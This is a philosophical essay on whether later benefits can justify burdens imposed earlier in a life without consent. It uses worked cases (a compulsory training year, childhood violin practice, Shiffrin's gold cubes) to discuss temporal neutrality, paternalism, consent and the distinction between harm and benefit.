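# Whether later benefits can justify burdens imposed earlier in a person's life without their consent

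## What is the question, and what would count as compensation?

People often bear burdens they did not choose for the sake of benefits that reach them years later. Parents keep a child at school. A surgeon operates on an unconscious patient, who then faces months of painful recovery. Governments take pension contributions out of wages, even from workers who would rather have the money now. Moral philosophers ask whether the later benefit can justify the earlier burden, and what, if anything, the people who imposed the burden still owe once the benefit has come. To answer, they draw on work about paternalism (roughly, interfering with people for their own good) and on theories of distribution, which mostly concern how to share goods among different people but also how to spread them over a single life.

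A burden is a cost to a person at some time in their life, such as pain or the loss of time, liberty or an opportunity. Someone imposes a burden on another person by causing it without that person's prior agreement, whether the person refused, was not asked or could not be asked. A life stage is a period of one person's life, considered as the bearer of the benefits and burdens that fall within it.

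### A draft for one's own good

Mara is twenty. Her government drafts her into a year of training solely for her own good. The army, employers and taxpayers gain nothing from it. Her welfare is normally 16 units a year. It falls by 10 in the training year, runs 2 above normal in each of the next fifteen years, and then returns to normal. She gains 30 units in total after the training, which leaves her with a net gain of 20.

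| | Age 20 | Each year from 21 to 35 | Total over the 16 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The state leaves her alone | 16 | 16 | 256 |
| She trains and the gain arrives | 6 | 18 | 276 |
| She trains and the gain never comes | 6 | 16 | 246 |

Nobody can measure a life this finely. People usually argue about whether such schemes are worth it, so the example uses numbers to stipulate that this one is, although the benefits make up for Mara's burdens only at the end of the fifth good year. The remaining question is whether the government may do this to her.

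That may depend on what passed between Mara and the officials beforehand, so the case comes in four versions.

- She agreed. Officials told her honestly what the year would be like and she said yes.
- Nobody could ask her. She was unconscious in hospital on the last day for enrolment, and once a name is on the list nobody can take it off.
- Officials could have asked her and did not.
- She refused. Officials asked, she understood the offer and said no, and they drafted her anyway.

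In the first version nobody imposes anything, so it is the control for the other three. The welfare figures are the same in all four. This is unrealistic, because people usually suffer more from things they resent. Some philosophers also think that having someone overrule you makes your life go worse in itself. For them, the loss of 10 already includes that harm, and the training is slightly milder to keep the total at 10. Because the figures are fixed, anyone who judges the four versions differently must appeal to something other than how well Mara's life went.

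In a risky version of the case, the gain comes with probability 0.8. Mara's expected gain is then 24 units, which leaves her 14 ahead on average, but one time in five she ends up 10 units worse off than if the government had left her alone. We can judge the draft ex ante, by her prospects before anyone knows the outcome, or ex post, by how things turned out for her. Ex ante, the draft is favourable to Mara, as it would be at any probability above one third. If she is unlucky, it is bad for her ex post.

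The case leaves two complications aside. Her gain improves a life that was already going tolerably, rather than rescuing her from something, as in the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's example of gold cubes that break a man's arm and make him rich. The calculation also assumes that the woman of thirty-five is the same person as the girl of twenty. Derek Parfit (1973) argued in *Later selves and moral principles* that the connections holding a life together come in degrees.

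### Choosing it for oneself

Suppose instead that Mara has a bad tooth and books a painful treatment. She too accepts a loss now for a larger gain later, and hardly anyone would say she needs to justify it. Brink's *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* (2010) uses dental care, a stock example in this literature, to illustrate the traditional view of prudence. On this view, when a benefit or harm occurs in a life does not matter in itself, and a person should care equally about all parts of her life. Brink calls giving up a nearer good for a greater one later a "now-for-later sacrifice". He follows the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought that one's feelings a year from now should matter as much as one's feelings in the next minute, if one could predict both with equal certainty. That condition covers the risky draft, since a 0.8 chance of gaining 30 counts for less than a sure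 30 because it is less likely, not because it comes later.

Temporal neutrality also applies to concern for other people. A government that cared equally about all parts of Mara's life would conclude that she is better off trained. But in a passage Brink quotes, Adam Smith imagined an impartial spectator who stands at the same distance from a man's present and his future, and who applauds the prudent man for his "self-command". The prudent man makes the sacrifice himself. If officials hauled Mara to the dentist and held her in the chair, she would have the same pain and the same sound tooth afterwards, but the spectator would have no self-command to applaud. He might still think the outcome good for her, but the rationality of booking a dental appointment doesn't settle whether he should approve of the officials.

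### The separateness of persons

Now suppose the training does Mara no good and instead raises a stranger's welfare by 2 a year for fifteen years. Their combined welfare rises by 20, as before, but Mara is 10 worse off.

Utilitarians, who judge acts by total welfare, have no objection in principle to burdening one person for another's greater benefit. John Rawls charged that their theory "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". The idea behind this charge, now called the separateness of persons, is that each of us has one life and one person's gain does not make up for another's loss. In Robert Nozick's version, on which Brink relies most, someone used for another's benefit gets no "overbalancing good" in return. Within a single life the difficulty seems to vanish, because the person who makes the sacrifice also receives the benefit. Brink therefore calls compensation "automatic".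 But this ensures only that any gain goes to the person who bore the burden, and when the benefit is uncertain there may be no gain.

Parfit tested the intuition by asking whether we should let a child undergo some hardship that will bring either a greater benefit to the child himself as an adult or a similar benefit to somebody else. Most of us, Parfit thought, would say that it matters who benefits, because if the benefit is the child's own "there can at least be no unfairness". This answers one objection to the hardship but leaves room for others. Parfit's question was also about *letting* a hardship happen, whereas Mara's government makes one happen.

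Utilitarians have replies. *Separateness of Persons*, an online article that the philosopher Richard Chappell co-wrote, argues that the demand for compensation rests on the egoistic assumption that other people's gains should not matter to us. Anyone who supports taxing high incomes to help people in need already accepts that a cost to one person can be right without any return to that person. Nozick also wrote that there is no "social entity" that undergoes a sacrifice for its own good, as a person does. An essay in *Reading Nozick* (1981), a collection on his book, replies that utilitarians need no such entity, only the belief, which most people share, that it is better for one person to benefit greatly than for another to benefit slightly.

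If these critics are right, a burden can be justified without compensation. Mara's case raises the converse question of whether compensation is enough to justify a burden, which the debate about utilitarianism was not designed to answer. Rawls and Nozick wanted to discredit trade-offs between people, and they granted trade-offs within a life, "at least for the sake of argument" as Brink puts it. Nozick's contrast also changes two things at once, because it compares people who *choose* some pain for their own greater benefit with people who are *forced* to bear a burden for the benefit of others. In the last three versions of her case, Mara benefits as the first group does, but she did not choose the burden. The trade-off within her life is easier to defend than one between her and a stranger, because one serious objection no longer applies, but it is still harder to defend than choosing to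 go to the dentist.

### Two senses of "compensate"

Much of the confusion about cases like Mara's comes from the word "compensate", which has two senses.

In the first, a gain compensates for a loss when it is at least as large as the loss and goes to the person who bore it. In intrapersonal compensation, a benefit at one point in a life makes up for a burden at another point in the same life. Parfit distinguished compensation from two kinds of outweighing. One burden *factually* outweighs another when it is greater. It *morally* outweighs the other when we ought to relieve it even if that means leaving the other unrelieved. Benefits and burdens can outweigh each other in the same ways. Compensation requires that the benefit and the burden fall to the same person, but neither kind of outweighing does. So a utilitarian can accept that the stranger's 30 units do nothing to compensate Mara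 and still hold that they morally outweigh her 10.

The second sense of compensation is making amends. Suppose a neighbour takes your car without asking, drives it for a day, and returns it washed and with a full tank. You may well be better off than if he had left it alone, but he still owes you an apology, and perhaps a promise not to do it again. Amends are made for a wrong, by the wrongdoer or someone answering for the wrongdoer. The dentist who hurt you during treatment you asked for owes you no amends, however much it hurt.

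Mara's extra 30 units compensate her in the first sense, by stipulation. It is hard to see how they could be amends, because officials planned the gain before they had done anything to apologise for, and she would have received the same 30 if she had agreed. If they wronged her by going ahead after she refused, anything they owe her for that, such as an apology, money or an admission that they had no right, is in addition to the 30 units. So "it worked out well for her, so she has nothing to complain about" combines two claims, that the gain covers her loss and that nobody wronged her. The first is true in Mara's case, but the rival accounts disagree about whether the second follows from it.

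The officials may also have acted rightly even though something about the bad year is still regrettable. *Separateness of Persons* says that, in trade-offs between people, a benefit to one may outweigh a smaller harm to another without cancelling it, and the harm remains regrettable for the sake of the person who suffered it. It is less clear that a bad year remains regrettable in this way once the same person has had the good years.

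### Paternalism, consent and three accounts

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, one person acts paternalistically towards another when he interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy, does so without the other's consent, and does so only because he believes it will promote the other's welfare, interests or values. Drafting Mara without her agreement meets all three conditions. Acting *without* someone's consent is broader than acting *against* it, because it includes cases where the person knows nothing of what is going on and so has neither agreed nor objected. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, begins from the narrower formula of interference against a person's will, under which only the version in which Mara refused is a clear case. The wider definition also covers the versions in which officials did not ask her or could not ask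 her. It suits the question here better, since somebody else brought about the burden in all three versions. Cholbi and the encyclopedia agree that there was no paternalism in the first version, in which Mara consented.

Overriding her refusal also requires what the encyclopedia calls hard paternalism. A soft paternalist would interfere only long enough to find out whether Mara understood the offer and was choosing freely. Since she understood it and was choosing freely, a soft paternalist would have to accept her refusal.

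Consent in the ordinary sense is agreement given beforehand, freely and with an understanding of what is coming. Philosophers have proposed two substitutes for cases where it is missing. Subsequent consent is agreement given after the act. Hypothetical consent is agreement the person would have given if asked under specified conditions, for instance with full information.

Three accounts of when a later gain justifies an imposed burden organise most of the debate.

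On the balancing account, the gain justifies the burden when the person's life as a whole goes better as a result. For Mara, that means comparing 276 with 256.

On the contractualist account, best known in T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if someone it affects could reasonably reject a principle that allowed it. The size of a person's complaint against a principle depends on how much she stands to lose under it compared with the alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a closely related view based on agreement, on which we might all accept compulsory seat belts, for example, because we know that we tend to discount future benefits. Contractualists also appeal to the separateness of persons, as Brink (1993) describes in *The separateness of persons, distributive norms, and moral theory*, to argue that a distribution must be acceptable to each person it affects.

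On the consent account, a net gain justifies the burden only if the person's actual, later or hypothetical agreement supports it. The philosopher Jonathan Parry has recently defended a similar view. According to the summary in LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026), he argues that competent people have a right to control how others may use their good, much as they do with their bodies or property. *The Duty Against Paternalism* contains a stricter position, that protecting someone's freedom means intervening in her life only with her consent. It also classes as consequentialist, rather than liberal, the common belief that paternalism is permissible towards people who cannot consent. Most people would first appeal to that belief to defend the officials who enrolled Mara while she was unconscious.

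## Is a net gain over the whole life enough?

Defenders of the balancing account think the government may draft Mara because 276 is more than 256. They need a way to add up the benefits and burdens of a life, and a reason why the total should determine what other people may do to her.

People who think a net gain is enough can appeal to temporal neutrality, the principle behind going to the dentist, to support adding up benefits and burdens across a life. Sidgwick's classic statement of it, which Brink quotes in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, is that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". Sidgwick treated a person's good as a mathematical whole made up of parts from different moments of their life. He counted only pleasure as good, but he thought the principle held on any other view of what is good for someone. Even Rawls called this kind of neutrality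 "a feature of being rational".

Someone can care equally about all parts of a life without treating them equally. Brink compares this to raising two children, one of whom has a serious disability. The parent may have to spend more on that child without caring any less about the other. In the same way, someone who cares equally about all of Mara's years can make one of them worse for the sake of the next fifteen.

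### From prudence to permission

The argument for the draft then has three steps.

1. Accepting the training is prudent for Mara.
2. If accepting a burden is prudent for a person, other people may impose it on her.
3. So the government may draft Mara.

The figures seem to guarantee step 1, the prudence premise. For Brink, prudence is mainly about objective reasons, which depend on the facts of a person's situation whether or not she knows them. So Mara has a reason to train even if she can't see it, and the prudence premise is as true when she refuses as when she agrees. Anyone who thinks her refusal matters has to dispute step 2, the transfer premise, which turns Mara's reason into a permission for other people.

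The transfer premise is false in this simple form. It would be prudent for millions of people to drink less, save more or leave their husbands, but it would be wrong for their neighbours to force them to. A balancer (a defender of the balancing account) therefore has to add that the people who impose the burden must know what they are doing, weigh the misery of coercion against the gain, and have no gentler way to produce the same gain. We can suppose that Mara's officials meet these conditions, so the restricted premise still covers her.

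There is a good case for the restricted premise. Officials who care equally about all of Mara's years have the same reason to favour the training that she has. Imposing it would not sacrifice her to anyone else, because the 30 units are hers, and it would not gamble with her, at least when the gain is certain. If they leave her alone, she ends up 20 units worse off than she would with the training. Most people already accept that it is sometimes right to impose on someone what is prudent for them. Parents send reluctant children to school and surgeons operate on unconscious patients, and the obvious explanation is that the child and the patient come out ahead. Perhaps we make an exception for competent adults only because they usually know their own interests better than officials do, but in Mara's case we have stipulated that the officials know better.

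A balancer can also ask why a refusal at twenty should count for so much. Mara refuses in one year, and if her refusal is respected, she loses a benefit in each of the next fifteen. If every part of her life deserves equal concern, it seems odd to give one part a veto.

Brink's discussion suggests a reply, although he has another purpose. He wants to explain how a person can decide anything when most of her life is absent at any given moment. He compares her to a nation, which acts when its deputies act on its behalf. In the same way, the present self acts as the representative of the whole person. If that is right, Mara at twenty is the only deputy the whole Mara has, rather than one faction outvoting the others. She may decide badly, but a wiser neighbour doesn't gain authority over a country because its government is foolish, and officials don't become Mara's deputies because they can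 weigh benefits and burdens better than she can. This doesn't refute the transfer premise, since some people think that outsiders may intervene when a government is bad enough. But it does show that temporal neutrality can't establish the premise by itself, because a view about how much each year counts doesn't settle who gets to decide.

The school and surgery examples support the balancer less than they seem to. In *The 'Intrinsic Goods of Childhood' and the Just Society*, Gheaus (2015) assumes that adults may, and often must, make children accept what is good for them, but that nobody should ever force such goods on another adult. If the difference lies in the authority that parents and states have over children, we can't conclude anything about Mara from the school example. The unconscious patient is a better example for the balancer because he is an adult, but he has not refused anything.

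Nozick doesn't give a balancer much help either. In the passage that Brink quotes, Nozick complains that a person used for the benefit of others gets no overbalancing good, "and no one is entitled to force this upon him". It doesn't follow that someone is entitled to force the burden on him when he does get an overbalancing good. You may not take a stranger's car without paying for it, even if you would be allowed to buy it with his consent, and leaving the money on the drive doesn't make the taking permissible. Mara's officials would also be inflicting a bad year on somebody else rather than choosing one for themselves.

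### Counting bad years for more

The prudence premise has gone unchallenged so far because the plain sum is +20. But equal concern for every part of a life doesn't require us to judge the life by a plain sum. Brink distinguishes temporal neutrality from temporal impartiality, a looser idea that requires only this equal concern. People who agree that everyone in a society deserves equal concern still disagree about whether to maximise the total, equalise the shares or help the worst off. Dennis McKerlie, a philosopher whose work Brink cites, has explored the same options for the different times in one life.

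One way to give the bad years more weight is to score each year's welfare with a function that rises more and more slowly, and then add the scores. This reflects a judgement that a unit of welfare matters more in a worse year. That judgement is separate from the fact that a rich person gets less out of an extra pound, because *w* already measures how well the year goes for Mara.

| Score for a year at welfare *w* | Loss in the training year | Gain over the next fifteen years | Verdict |
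| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *w* (plain sum) | 10 | 30 | For the draft |
| √*w* | 1.55 | 3.64 | For the draft |
| −1/*w* | 5/48 | 5/48 | Exact tie |
| −1/*w*² | 0.024 | 0.012 | Against the draft |

When Mara drops from 16 to 6, her score falls by 1/6 − 1/16, which is 5/48. Each good year lifts her from 16 to 18 and adds 1/16 − 1/18, which is 1/144. Fifteen good years therefore add 5/48, which produces the tie. With this score, a small improvement at level 6 counts about seven times as much as the same improvement at level 16, compared with about 1.6 times as much with the square root. Someone who cared only about the worst year would reject the draft however large the later gain, because 6 is less than 16.

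The choice of scoring rule matters more when the gain is uncertain. Under the plain sum, the risky draft was worth it for Mara at any probability of success above one third. Under the square root, the threshold is about 0.43, so the actual chance of 0.8 is still high enough. Under −1/*w*, the draft breaks even only if the gain is guaranteed, so it is not worth it at 0.8.

So a person can give no weight to when benefits and burdens occur, accept that Mara's later gains compensate for her earlier loss, and still deny that she should go through with it. Judging that her life goes better as a whole involves deciding how to weigh bad years against good ones, and comparing the totals of 276 and 256 is only the simplest way to do that.

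The version of the case in which Mara agrees helps test how strong the priority for bad years should be. If the −1/*w*² score is right, she makes a mistake when she signs up, just as officials do when they draft her. Few people would tell her that. Plenty of people choose a miserable year of training for a moderately better career, and we don't think them foolish. A defender of the strong priority could answer that it applies to officials and not to Mara, since she may choose a bad year for herself that others may not impose on her. I think this is the more attractive answer, and it is also a reason to reject the transfer premise, because a burden can be light enough for her to choose but too heavy for others to impose.

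Another problem is how to identify the bad part of a life. Brink objects to applying distributive principles within a life because its segments overlap, so any moment belongs to indefinitely many of them. If we avoid the overlap by cutting the life into momentary slices, the slices don't last long enough to receive compensation. Mara's case supports his objection. Suppose we score her sixteen years in two-year blocks, using the average welfare in each. The block with the training year also contains a good year, so it averages 12, while the other seven average 18. On −1/*w* the loss is 3/144 and the gain is 7/144, so the draft now wins what was a tie, though nothing in Mara's life has changed. Even −1/*w*² now favours it. The result also depends on where we place zero on the welfare scale. If we add 10 to every figure, −1/*w* favours the draft even year by year.

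That makes me doubt that any exact threshold means much, although it doesn't refute the idea behind the scoring. Someone who cares about Mara may reasonably give extra weight to a wretched period of her life without having a formula for it. Calling the draft *unfair* to her at twenty is a further claim, because we owe fairness to a person with a claim, and a year of her life is not a person.

### Velleman on the shape of a life

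All of these scores make the value of a life depend on how well each part of it goes. Velleman (2015) rejects that assumption in "Well-Being and Time", a 1991 essay reprinted in *Beyond Price*. He asks the reader to imagine two lives. One starts with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth and climbs to success and a peaceful retirement. The other starts with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and slides through a disastrous middle age into a miserable old one. Every moment in one life has a counterpart in the other at which the person is equally well off, so total well-being is the same. Velleman thinks most people would still say that the life that improves is better.

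He adds that when we read the opening chapters of a biography, we learn how well the child fared but think that almost everything about how good the life will be is still open. If welfare simply accumulated, we would instead count a happy childhood as welfare already secured, and fifteen bad years as permanently lowering the best total the subject could reach.

Velleman's explanation is that later events change the meaning of earlier ones. In one of his examples, a person has ten troubled years of marriage, then divorces and is happy with someone else. In another, the same ten years lead to happiness in the same marriage. The person may be equally well off at each moment in both lives. In the first life the later happiness *offsets* the bad years, and in the second it *redeems* them, because it was built on them. He draws the same contrast between someone who learns from a misfortune and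 someone who suffers one and then reads an encyclopedia. The second person may learn just as much, but the misfortune is not redeemed, because the learning did not come from it.

The National Humanities Center's *Narrative and Personal Good* (2010) points out that people who tie a person's good to narrative mean to say something that we couldn't say equally well in other terms. A sceptic might suspect that they are only describing ordinary welfare, since the spouse whose marriage matured has extra pride or peace of mind, which belongs in the yearly figures. Velleman says that if peace of mind were all we wanted, we might as well forget the misfortune or think about something pleasant. People want to make peace with their past, and a substitute pleasure of equal size won't do. I find this persuasive about what people want, but it is less clear that it proves anything about how well off they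 are.

If Velleman is right, the balancer's case is somewhat stronger. Mara's bad year comes early enough for something to come of it, and if her later successes come from what she learned in training, her life may be better than the total of 276 suggests. (Her welfare does fall back to 16 at thirty-six, so her life doesn't improve steadily.) It doesn't matter here that she didn't choose the training, because Velleman thinks people can redeem even grave illnesses and freak accidents, which nobody chooses, by learning from them. Brink allows that someone who cares equally about all parts of a life could prefer an upward path if it really makes the life better, though he doesn't defend the view.

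But a balancer who accepts this loses the arithmetic that made the balancing account look decisive. Velleman does not think that any formula could recover the value of a life from its yearly figures, because the same figures can belong to different stories. Officials also can't redeem the bad year themselves. They can arrange it, and perhaps the good years, but whether the training becomes part of a life that Mara can make sense of depends largely on her. A woman who refused the training and resented it for years might have the worse story, even if we stipulate that she is no worse off in any given year.

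Velleman's view of moments is the most difficult part of his account for the balancer. He does not think that the value of a whole life overrides what is good for a person at a particular time. He thinks a person has real interests both in each moment and in her life as a whole. Later success can change what a bad year meant, but not how bad it was. He also suggests that the two kinds of good may not always be exchangeable. If they aren't, Mara could come out ahead over her whole life and still have suffered a loss at twenty that nothing has made up for.

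### The goods of childhood

The transfer premise is most plausible when the person is a child. In a hypothetical case, seven-year-old Ivo's parents put him into violin training, with six hours of practice a day and hardly any free time until he turns eighteen. Nobody asks whether he wants this, and he is often miserable. He then has a splendid career and a much better adult life than he would have had without the training.

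Many people would approve of the career. Brennan, in *The Intrinsic Goods of Childhood*, calls the view behind this reaction so mainstream that it passes unnoticed. On that view, only adult welfare counts, and we value the goods of childhood for what they contribute to adult life. She says decisions about children's health care often rest on their future well-being and heavily discount how they are faring now.

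The philosopher Michael Slote thinks some such discount is correct. In a passage that Velleman quotes, he claims that later events "naturally and automatically" count for more when we judge how good a life is. According to the teaching blog Lifespan Ethics (2025), he argues that school glories count for little in a life, and that one period of life can matter less than others, as the time we spend dreaming does. Many goods of childhood are "period relative", important at the time but not in the life as a whole, and so is winning at shuffleboard in old age. What happens in the prime of life counts towards the whole. According to the blog, Slote attributes the lower weight to the time of life itself, not to children's irrationality.

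Slote's view departs from temporal neutrality, so a balancer who follows Sidgwick can't adopt it. It also lets parents impose more on their children. Suppose the training burdens Ivo by 4 units a year for eleven years and benefits him by only 1 unit a year for the next forty. The loss is 44 and the gain is 40, so temporally neutral parents would let him play. If childhood counts at half weight, the loss falls to 22 and the training brings a net gain of 18.

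That result should make us look harder at the evidence for the discount. Slote's best examples are triumphs. Even if winning the egg-and-spoon race adds little to a life, it doesn't follow that years of misery at the same age subtract little. Velleman doubts that timing explains our judgments even about triumphs. He imagines offering a politician ten years of success, in either his thirties or his fifties, without telling him anything else about his life, and suspects that the politician wouldn't care which. We prefer the later decade only when we hear that it is the culmination of a long struggle and that the earlier one precedes a collapse. Also, the people who find childhood trivial are adults looking back on it.

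*Saplings or Caterpillars* suggests that both sides could be partly right, because how well children's lives go for them is a separate question from how important those lives are. Children might have better lives than adults even if adults' lives are more important. So even if Slote were right about importance, Ivo's parents would not have shown that his misery was small.

Gheaus goes much further in the other direction, holding that childhood is valuable for its own sake and that a good adulthood therefore cannot compensate for a miserable childhood. She counts free time, unstructured play, experimental social life and a sense of being carefree among the things that make a childhood good. She draws on Norvin Richards, who worries that talented children trained for stardom have little in their lives except work. To test the reader's intuitions, she describes two worlds in which schools close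 on a snowy day. In one, the children play outside while their parents struggle to get to work. In the other, the children stay in and do extra homework sent by email, and twenty years later they are slightly better off. She expects that people from the first world would never trade their childhoods for the slightly better adulthood, though people from the second may not understand why.

The story works well against small gains, but Ivo's gain is large, and here Gheaus's argument has a gap. Being forty is also valuable for its own sake, yet a bad year at forty can be worth it for later benefits. So the intrinsic value of childhood doesn't by itself show that nothing later can make up for losing it. Gheaus holds that play and free time are good for adults too, although adults can have them less easily. She argues that a deprived child can't simply catch up later because these goods also help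 children develop into flourishing adults. But Ivo, by stipulation, has become a flourishing adult, so that reason doesn't apply to him. Gheaus recognizes the difficulty in a related case, noting that to show extra adult years couldn't replace a childhood, one would have to explain why childhood has a different *kind* of value.

Velleman's view that a bad time can remain a loss even in an excellent life offers a partial explanation. But it would apply to Mara as much as to Ivo, so it doesn't single out childhood.

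I think the claim works better as one about what adults owe to children. Macleod (2018), in *Just Schools and Good Childhoods*, argues that just schools should help to provide the goods of childhood as well as prepare pupils for later life, and that children should have equal access to these goods. Gheaus, in *Children's Vulnerability and Legitimate Authority Over Children*, uses children's vulnerability to losing such goods, including discovering the world and experimenting with oneself, to determine what adults may legitimately do with their authority. Neither claim requires a good childhood to be worth more than any career. Each gives the child something like a minimum, above which parents can weigh later gains in the ordinary way. Half an hour of scales a day leaves Ivo plenty of time for the goods of childhood, but his parents would exceed their authority by requiring six hours a day,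 which leaves very little, even if he grew up to thank them.

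## Does it matter whether the burden prevents a harm or adds a benefit?

Ivo's training brought him a splendid career, but it did not prevent any harm. Suppose instead that he has a joint disease, and that six hours of exercises a day until he turns eighteen are the only way to keep him walking. He loses the same afternoons, is miserable just as often, and gains as much in adult life. Few people would say that his parents exceed their authority by making him do the exercises. If the burdens and benefits are equal in both cases, a defender of the balancing account has trouble explaining why the cases seem so different.

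### The rescuer and the gold cubes

Seana Shiffrin offered an explanation in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (*Legal Theory*, 1999). She was writing about lawsuits in which a child with a painful, incurable condition seeks damages from the people responsible for his birth. He could not have existed without the condition, and his life is worth living despite it, so it is hard to say whether anyone has harmed him.

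In *Wrongful Life and the Counterfactual Element in Harming*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg compared the parents or doctors in a wrongful life lawsuit to a rescuer who pulls a drowning woman out of the sea and cannot avoid breaking her arm. She would have died without him, so the benefit of the rescue offsets the injury. On balance he has not harmed her, and he owes her nothing. The argument relies on what is now called the counterfactual comparative account of harming, on which an event harms you if and only if you would have been better off without it. *What it means for an event to harm* describes this account as traditionally the more prominent one.

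Shiffrin agrees with Feinberg that the rescuer owes nothing, but for a different reason. She thinks the rescuer both harms and benefits the woman, and that he is allowed to break her arm because he does it to prevent something worse. The rescue prevents a greater harm and also leaves the woman better off overall, so Shiffrin needed a case where the burden brings a net gain without preventing a greater harm.

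A man called Wealthy wants to share his fortune with the people of a neighbouring island, who are comfortable and don't need money. He can do this only by flying over and dropping cubes of gold worth $5 million each. He tries not to hit anyone, though he knows a cube could maim or kill. Most islanders are surprised and pleased. One cube lands on a man called Unlucky and breaks his arm. Unlucky keeps the gold and is better off, all things considered.

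By Feinberg's reasoning, Unlucky is in the same position as the swimmer. Shiffrin thinks that Wealthy owes Unlucky an apology and repair for the injury, whereas the rescuer owes the swimmer neither. If she is right, the swimmer's net gain can't explain why the rescuer is blameless. She concludes that we may generally inflict a smaller harm on someone without consent to prevent a greater one, but not to provide a pure benefit, a good that neither removes nor prevents a harm. She thinks, for example, that giving a stranger a supernormal memory or twenty extra IQ points would not justify breaking their arm.

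Singh, in *The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism*, turns this distinction into a principle. The principle permits knowingly doing someone non-trivial harm without her consent only if you reasonably expect to save her from an existing or anticipated harm, and the harm you do is smaller than the one you prevent. A benefit alone, however large, cannot justify such a harm under this principle.

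### Choosing a harm and inflicting one

The asymmetry depends on distinguishing harms from missing benefits, and Shiffrin thinks comparative accounts of harm can't do this. On those accounts, harming someone means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been, so the same condition harms someone who was about to be slightly better off and benefits someone who was about to be slightly worse off. Shiffrin instead identifies harms by their kind, such as broken limbs, disabilities, episodes of pain, significant losses and death. She suggests that all of these, unlike merely missing a benefit, open a gap between a person's life and her will, so that she endures part of her life instead of directing it.

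This explains why a person may choose a harm that others may not inflict on her. Suppose Unlucky had agreed to a broken arm for $5 million. His arm would hurt just as much, but the injury would be part of his own plan, and Shiffrin thinks that willingly choosing a harm can close the gap partly or perhaps entirely. This also gives a reason to judge the four versions of Mara's case differently, because she spends the training year doing what she decided to do only in the version where she agreed.

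MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’*, a 2012 handout for a philosophy of law course, raises the question of whether Shiffrin's definition leaves any room for harming oneself voluntarily. If choosing a broken arm closed the gap completely, a man who had his arm broken to win a bet would not be harmed, which is hard to believe. The definition would also make it nearly trivial that harms need consent, because a harm would be, in part, something one had not chosen. Shiffrin can say that choosing closes the gap only partly, since the man still can't lift a cup, but then the gap explains less of why choice matters so much.

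### Would a larger payment change the verdict?

Shiffrin holds that even a billion dollars, let alone $5 million, would not entitle Wealthy to break Unlucky's arm. Her view therefore differs from the idea that harms and benefits lie on one scale and harms count for more. The MIT handout sketches such a scale, with a neutral point in the middle. A harm weighs more than a benefit of the same size, and each further unit of either adds less weight. If we ignore that last feature and count losses double, Mara's loss of 10 units weighs 20 against her gain of 30, so the officials may still draft her. If losses count triple, the two sides are equal, and any further gain would justify drafting her. On such a scale, a large enough benefit would normally permit an agent to impose the harm.

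For a single scale to imply that no benefit could justify the injury, the value of benefits would have to level off before it matched the disvalue of a broken arm. But then Unlucky would not be better off overall, and the example stipulates that he is. A defender of the single scale could say that it measures moral weight, not welfare, so a gain can be large for Unlucky and still not justify the injury. That is close to Shiffrin's own view.

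Another objection is that Wealthy has already compensated Unlucky, since the gold is worth far more than any reasonable award for a broken arm. Shiffrin answers that a benefit delivered by the injuring act is not compensation for the injury. This is easy to accept in Unlucky's case, because his neighbours received the same gift without being injured. If his gold counts as compensation for the arm, he alone had to suffer an injury for what everyone else got free. Mara's case offers no such comparison, because nobody gets the 30 units without the bad year. For her, Shiffrin's answer has to rest on the difference between a gain that offsets a loss and an act that makes amends for one.

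The gold cubes example may also make the view look stronger than it is. The MIT handout points out that Wealthy risks killing people, which would be wrong even if every cube missed. It adds that money and bodily injury may be so different that there is no fact about whether Unlucky is better off. Another example in the handout avoids both problems, because nobody's life is at risk and the benefit is to the person's body. It seems permissible to burn someone's arm without his consent if that is the only way to keep his face from burning, but it is much less clear that you may burn his arm to make his face staggeringly attractive. Many people will see a difference here even though the injury is the same, so Wealthy's recklessness can't be the whole explanation, though it may be why people condemn him so quickly.

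### Schools, vaccines and bus rides

Vaccinating a child looks like an easy case for Shiffrin, because a sore arm and a day of fever are minor burdens compared with a dangerous disease. But many vaccinated children would never have caught the disease, so judged ex post, they bore the burden for nothing. Singh's principle allows for this because it requires only a *reasonable expectation* of preventing harm, which is an ex ante test. It doesn't matter that the child is healthy on the day of the injection, because the relevant condition is the one the vaccine prevents.

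Schooling is harder to classify because some lessons prevent harm and others add benefits. In a society that relies on written documents, an adult who can't read constantly depends on others, and Shiffrin could reasonably call this a harm. Being unable to read Latin is only the absence of a benefit. Which lessons prevent harm also depends on the society, since illiteracy was no great handicap where hardly anyone could read. This is awkward for someone who wants to identify harms without comparing people's situations with alternatives.

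Singh mentions parents who make their teenagers stay in and study to get into a good college, and thinks the degree of harm matters most in judging such paternalism. An evening indoors may be too slight a harm for Shiffrin's restriction to apply. Ivo's parents can't use this defence, because eleven years of misery is not a slight harm.

In *Baselines and Compensation*, Kamm (2003) doubts that the restriction fits ordinary parenting. Parents let their children take the bus to piano lessons, which slightly increases the risk of injury for the sake of a benefit that prevents no other harm. Kamm argues that Shiffrin would seem to have to condemn this. One could answer that a childhood without outings or lessons would itself be a harm, but then nearly every missing benefit could count as a harm, and the distinction would no longer restrict anything.

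Kamm's discussion suggests a better test, which is whether we would accept a smaller benefit to reduce the burden. If Wealthy could remove the danger by throwing smaller pieces of gold, he should do so, even though the islanders would get less. But nobody would want the rescuer to save the swimmer a little less thoroughly to spare her arm. Similarly, few people would give up reading lessons to spare a child boredom, but most would cut Ivo's practice to an hour a day, even at some cost to his career.

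Kamm uses this point against Shiffrin, who extends her own argument to childbirth. Shiffrin holds that all parents impose burdens on their children without consent, such as pain and having to cope with death, and so owe them help in bearing those burdens. Kamm replies that if we had to scale down the benefits of human life to avoid its burdens, we should prefer to create extremely happy, long-lived rabbits that never face a moral choice, which she thinks would be wrong. If she is right, some goods are worth their unavoidable burdens even though they don't rescue anyone from harm. Education may be one of these goods, at least the part without which a person would miss much of what makes a human life valuable. Shiffrin's distinction is clear for broken arms and bags of gold, but in cases between these, a good's importance seems to matter more than whether we describe it as a benefit or as the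 prevention of a harm.

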